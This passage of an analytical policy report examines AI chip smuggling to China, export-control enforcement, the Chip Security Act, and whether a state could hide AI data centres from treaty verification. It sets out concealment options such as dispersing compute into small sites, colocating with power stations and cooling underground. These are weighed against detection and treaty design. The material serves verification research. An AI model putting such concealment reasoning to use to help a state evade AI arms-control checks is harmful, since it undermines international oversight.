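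The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. Nvidia set no deadline for installing it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

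### Inspections and the new law

Government inspectors have had little money. In 2025 CNAS put BIS's enforcement budget at $55 million a year and smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases at $140 million. It urged Congress to approve the White House's request to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. Investigations have also been slow. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In December 2026 prosecutors were still gathering evidence, some of it from Nvidia, which they regard as a witness (The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*).

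Congress was then close to passing the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or counting advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

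In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to impose its own tool three weeks later supports Foster's account.

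The bill may leave smugglers room to prepare for inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable method and does not require them to be random. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but Iraq's emptied compound at Abu Ghraib and the stickers moved before the Commerce inspection both support the objection. That version also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps this deadline and becomes law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027, more than five years after the first controls.

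### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. Epoch AI leaves these rentals out of its total because the rules generally allowed them. On 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls, BIS announced a rule to restrict them. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

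According to MeriTalk, sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company to keep the seller from knowing, as smugglers have used shell companies to buy chips.

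## Could a state hide a large AI data centre?

A state that had smuggled chips, or bought them through shell companies, would still need somewhere to run them. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents draw about 100 MW of power and give off the same amount as heat. Estimates of how much computing a state could hide range from 0.1 per cent of the world's total to about 5 per cent, mostly because they were made to answer different questions.

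### What the estimates measure

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten use the number of untraced AI chips to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They do not show how they reach that figure. The limit would not hold if a company with a well-documented stock of chips let its government move some of them to a secret site.

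The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, gives a lower figure. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The plan requires each government to know where the other's chips are. The forecasters behind it, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of its text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the forecasters expect the two governments to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Alexander has also recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring equipment, so he has a stake in the plan.

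The group explained its reasoning in a supplement on covert projects, and a reader quoted the main estimate under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American enforcement are competent. The group's 80 per cent interval is that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. That leaves perhaps a one in ten chance that China could hide more. Alexander's remaining 1.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of this range.

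The one-year head start may be too short. Smugglers were already active in 2023, and Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025 would be about 3 per cent of 20.2 million. However, a later search might still find smuggled chips, and many may be in commercial data centres that a treaty would require China to declare. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large sites that owners could declare.

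| Source | What the figure measures | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database, November 2026 | Computing at sites that Epoch AI has listed one by one | 45% |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | Chips that Epoch AI traced to an owning company | 78% |
| AI Futures Project, reported by Alexander | Chips that the two governments could locate | 98.5% |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Computing in large sites that owners could declare | About 99% |

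The 45 and 78 per cent figures are based on what outsiders have already found, mostly from public sources. The 98.5 per cent figure is a prediction about governments that can demand private records. A state that planned to cheat would choose which records to hand over. Washington could check Nvidia's and TSMC's sales itself, but for chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China, it would depend much more on what Chinese companies chose to show.

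### Why detection gets harder below 10 MW

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides them. A site of that size draws 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual.

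Cooling towers are not economic below 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would normally use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and is cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioner that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

There is little evidence on how small a data centre must be to escape detection. In the one open study, Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they would have to rely mostly on satellites, because aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace and electricity records belong to its utilities.

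A state that hides its sites could do better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They did not study concealment in depth.

A state could put the chips where analysts already expect heat. A coal-fired power station that generates 1,000 MW of electricity also discards about 1,500 MW of heat. A 10 MW data centre on the same site would add less than 1 per cent to that, and its electricity would never cross the public grid. A 100 MW data centre would add about 7 per cent, which is still hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the station's output.

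The state could also put the data centre underground and pump its heat into a river. Removing 100 MW would take almost 5 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 5°C. This would avoid rooftop fans but require large pipes and a big river, and the warm water might show in a thermal image. The digging would also leave spoil heaps.

### What dispersal costs the hider

If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and a state hid 1.5 per cent of them, those 300,000 would draw about 300 MW, more than twice as much as Meta's Eagle Mountain site. The state would need more than 30 sites to keep each one under 10 MW.

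The world's total has probably grown since Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The 99 sites in its database in November 2026 had 15.7 GW of IT power. At 0.81 to 1.27 kW per H100-equivalent, the range among the sites compared earlier, they would hold 12 to 19 million. If they hold 45 per cent of the world's total, that total is between 27 and 43 million, and hiding 1.5 per cent of it would take 40 to 65 small sites.

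Splitting a training run between sites slows it, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, a site has to send about 2 terabytes of updates after each training step. This takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If the calculations in a step take 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94 per cent of the time.

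Researchers are reducing this penalty. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described work at Google DeepMind that made distributed training 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. He warned that such methods undermine policies based on monitoring large data centres. With that improvement, the exchange in the example would take 1.6 seconds and the chips would be idle only 14 per cent of the time. Methods that send less data can make each training step less useful, so the real loss would probably be larger.

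Dispersal also requires more people. If each of 30 sites needs 30 guards, electricians and technicians, 900 people know about at least one site. A single 300 MW site might need only 200. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of betraying the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is 59 per cent for the dispersed project and 18 per cent for the single site. The state can reduce this risk by telling the staff of a small site that they work for a bank or a telephone company, but some of them would have to know what the machines were for.

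Splitting a data centre into 30 small sites makes each one harder to find, but the watcher needs to find only one to prove a violation. If a single large site had a 50 per cent chance of discovery, dispersal would lower the overall risk only if each small site had less than a 2.3 per cent chance, assuming the chances are independent. They might not be, because if the state built all 30 to one design, finding one would make the others easier to recognise, as happened with China's missile silos.

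### What a hidden site could train

Whether a hidden 10 MW site matters depends on what a treaty forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training that uses more than a set total number of calculations. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues sets the strictest limit, 10²⁴ calculations. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, and the other two proposals set the limit at 10²⁷.

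An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. If real training achieves a third of that, and ignoring the cost of dispersal, a hidden project would reach the limits in these times:

| Limit | 1,000 chips (1 MW) | 10,000 chips (10 MW) | 300,000 chips (300 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 5 weeks | 3.5 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 year | 5 weeks | 28 hours |
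| 10²⁷ operations | 95 years | 9.5 years | 4 months |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because only a large hidden project could break it soon enough to be useful. They could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴, because a site too small to find could exceed it in five weeks. Scher and colleagues would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a few electric ovens, so their treaty would have to depend mainly on other methods.

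A violation also has to bring the cheater some advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development, by a factor of six (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8). If the next tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing would go 36 times slower (range 12 to 64). Work that took an unrestricted project one year would take the smaller, hidden one at least 12. This fits Alexander's report that the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade.

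The AI Futures Project says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and that further effort could significantly improve this part of the analysis. Most of its uncertainty about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast AI software is currently improving.

The same group wants legal computing to keep growing while regulators restrict new algorithms, because it expects algorithms, unlike chips, to leak to a hidden project. A growing legal stock would then leave the cheater further behind. A treaty that shut down most chips would instead increase the cheater's share. The 300,000 hidden chips are 1.5 per cent of 20 million, but if only 2 million were left running legally, they would be 13 per cent of the total in use. A government might also cheat without expecting its secret project to win, since the treaty would still slow its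 rival.

### The construction site outside Beijing

In early 2025 the Financial Times reported on satellite pictures showing deep excavations at a very large construction site outside Beijing. American officials believed it would be a wartime command centre. The blog post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests it might also, or even mainly, hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

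The pictures are evidence of the digging and its scale. Identifying the site as a command centre is an interpretation, though a plausible one for hardened bunkers near the capital. The suggestion that it contains a data centre is conjecture. The post argues that a secret AGI project would need a huge facility and that this site could accommodate one, but so could many other large sites in China. The post reports finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in a preliminary, non-specialist review, but adds that the Chinese government would conceal any evidence. In 2002, American analysts similarly attributed missing evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes to concealment.

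Heat is a better test. A 1 GW data centre would need about 83,000 cubic metres of cooling air a second if the air warmed by 10 degrees, and its fans or water intakes would have to reach the surface somewhere. If none have appeared by the time the complex is in use, it is very unlikely to contain a data centre of this size. It could still contain a 10 MW one, because a military headquarters needs computers and cooling anyway.

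### How treaty designs respond

The proposals try to make hidden sites less useful as well as easier to find. Their most important measure is to track each chip from the factory to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few companies can make the parts and machines needed. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not track.

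If tracking works, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock can only shrink after that. If 10 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year and the state could not replace them, a stock of 300,000 would fall to about 177,000 in five years.

Chip tracking is the part of the design most likely to keep working if a state adapts to it. Knowing how the tracking works does not help a government make chips, and a secret factory able to produce them would be larger and easier to find than a 10 MW data centre. Inspectors would still have to check the chips themselves, because labels can be moved onto dummies, as brokers allegedly did in the Super Micro case. They would need access to factories in China as well as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the two countries would verify each other's enforcement.

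Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at short notice. Their value depends on how short the notice is. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, or some 160 tonnes in all. About sixteen ten-tonne lorries could carry them away, and Iraq used about 100 trucks to remove equipment at Fallujah in 1991. The lorries could not take the cooling plant and the power supply, so inspectors who arrived late would find 10 MW of equipment with no obvious purpose. That would justify suspicion, but the owner could claim the building was waiting for its first customer.

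Five proposals include protections for whistleblowers, who can provide information that satellites cannot, as a defector did in Iraq in 1991. A state can adapt by employing fewer people, telling each of them less and threatening their families. These measures are easier at a 10 MW site than at a large one.

Two of the eight proposals include no method for finding hidden capacity, while others combine many. Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and checks that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Combining layers catches more cheating when they fail for different reasons, but the devices in or on chips can provide information only about chips that have entered the system. Finding a secret site depends mainly on satellites, sales records, intercepted communications and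 human sources. The Federation of American Scientists study also treats satellite imagery as one method among several.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows the ABM Treaty's wording on national technical means, which exempted existing construction practices from its ban on concealment. Data centres normally have roofs, so the same wording would not make their contents visible. A more useful rule would follow START, which required each side to display its mobile launchers on request. For example, it could require owners to leave cooling and power equipment uncovered so that satellites could at least measure a site's capacity.

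The AI Futures Project also hopes for new technology, particularly reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that could inspect a rival's secrets without revealing them. The project cannot yet count on either, and it asks other researchers to speed up the work. Lie detectors would also bring dangers, since a government could use them on its own citizens.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in just over two years and 1,000 in just over four. By then it would fit in sites that analysts can rarely distinguish from ordinary buildings in satellite images.

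Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden sites to be the first method to fail. Chip tracking would hold up better because it follows each chip individually, but a thief would need to steal fewer chips and inspectors would have more owners to watch. Later, once simpler chips were enough, a secret chip factory could become practical. Consumer graphics cards, which their analysis leaves out, might also become good enough to train a forbidden model.

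Alexander thinks agreements of this kind will become impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He therefore wants governments to get what they need from the deal before then, which he expects to be within a few decades. If the computing power needed to train such a model fell by a factor of three a year, governments would have much less time, unless the restrictions on algorithms worked. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked what would stop a secret project from reinventing the forbidden algorithms. An earlier reply had discussed restricting algorithms, but nobody answered this question on the page.

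A treaty could lower its limits each year to keep up. But if the limit were 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to consider thousands of data centres, and if it were 100, they would have to consider the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity as a data centre of that size.
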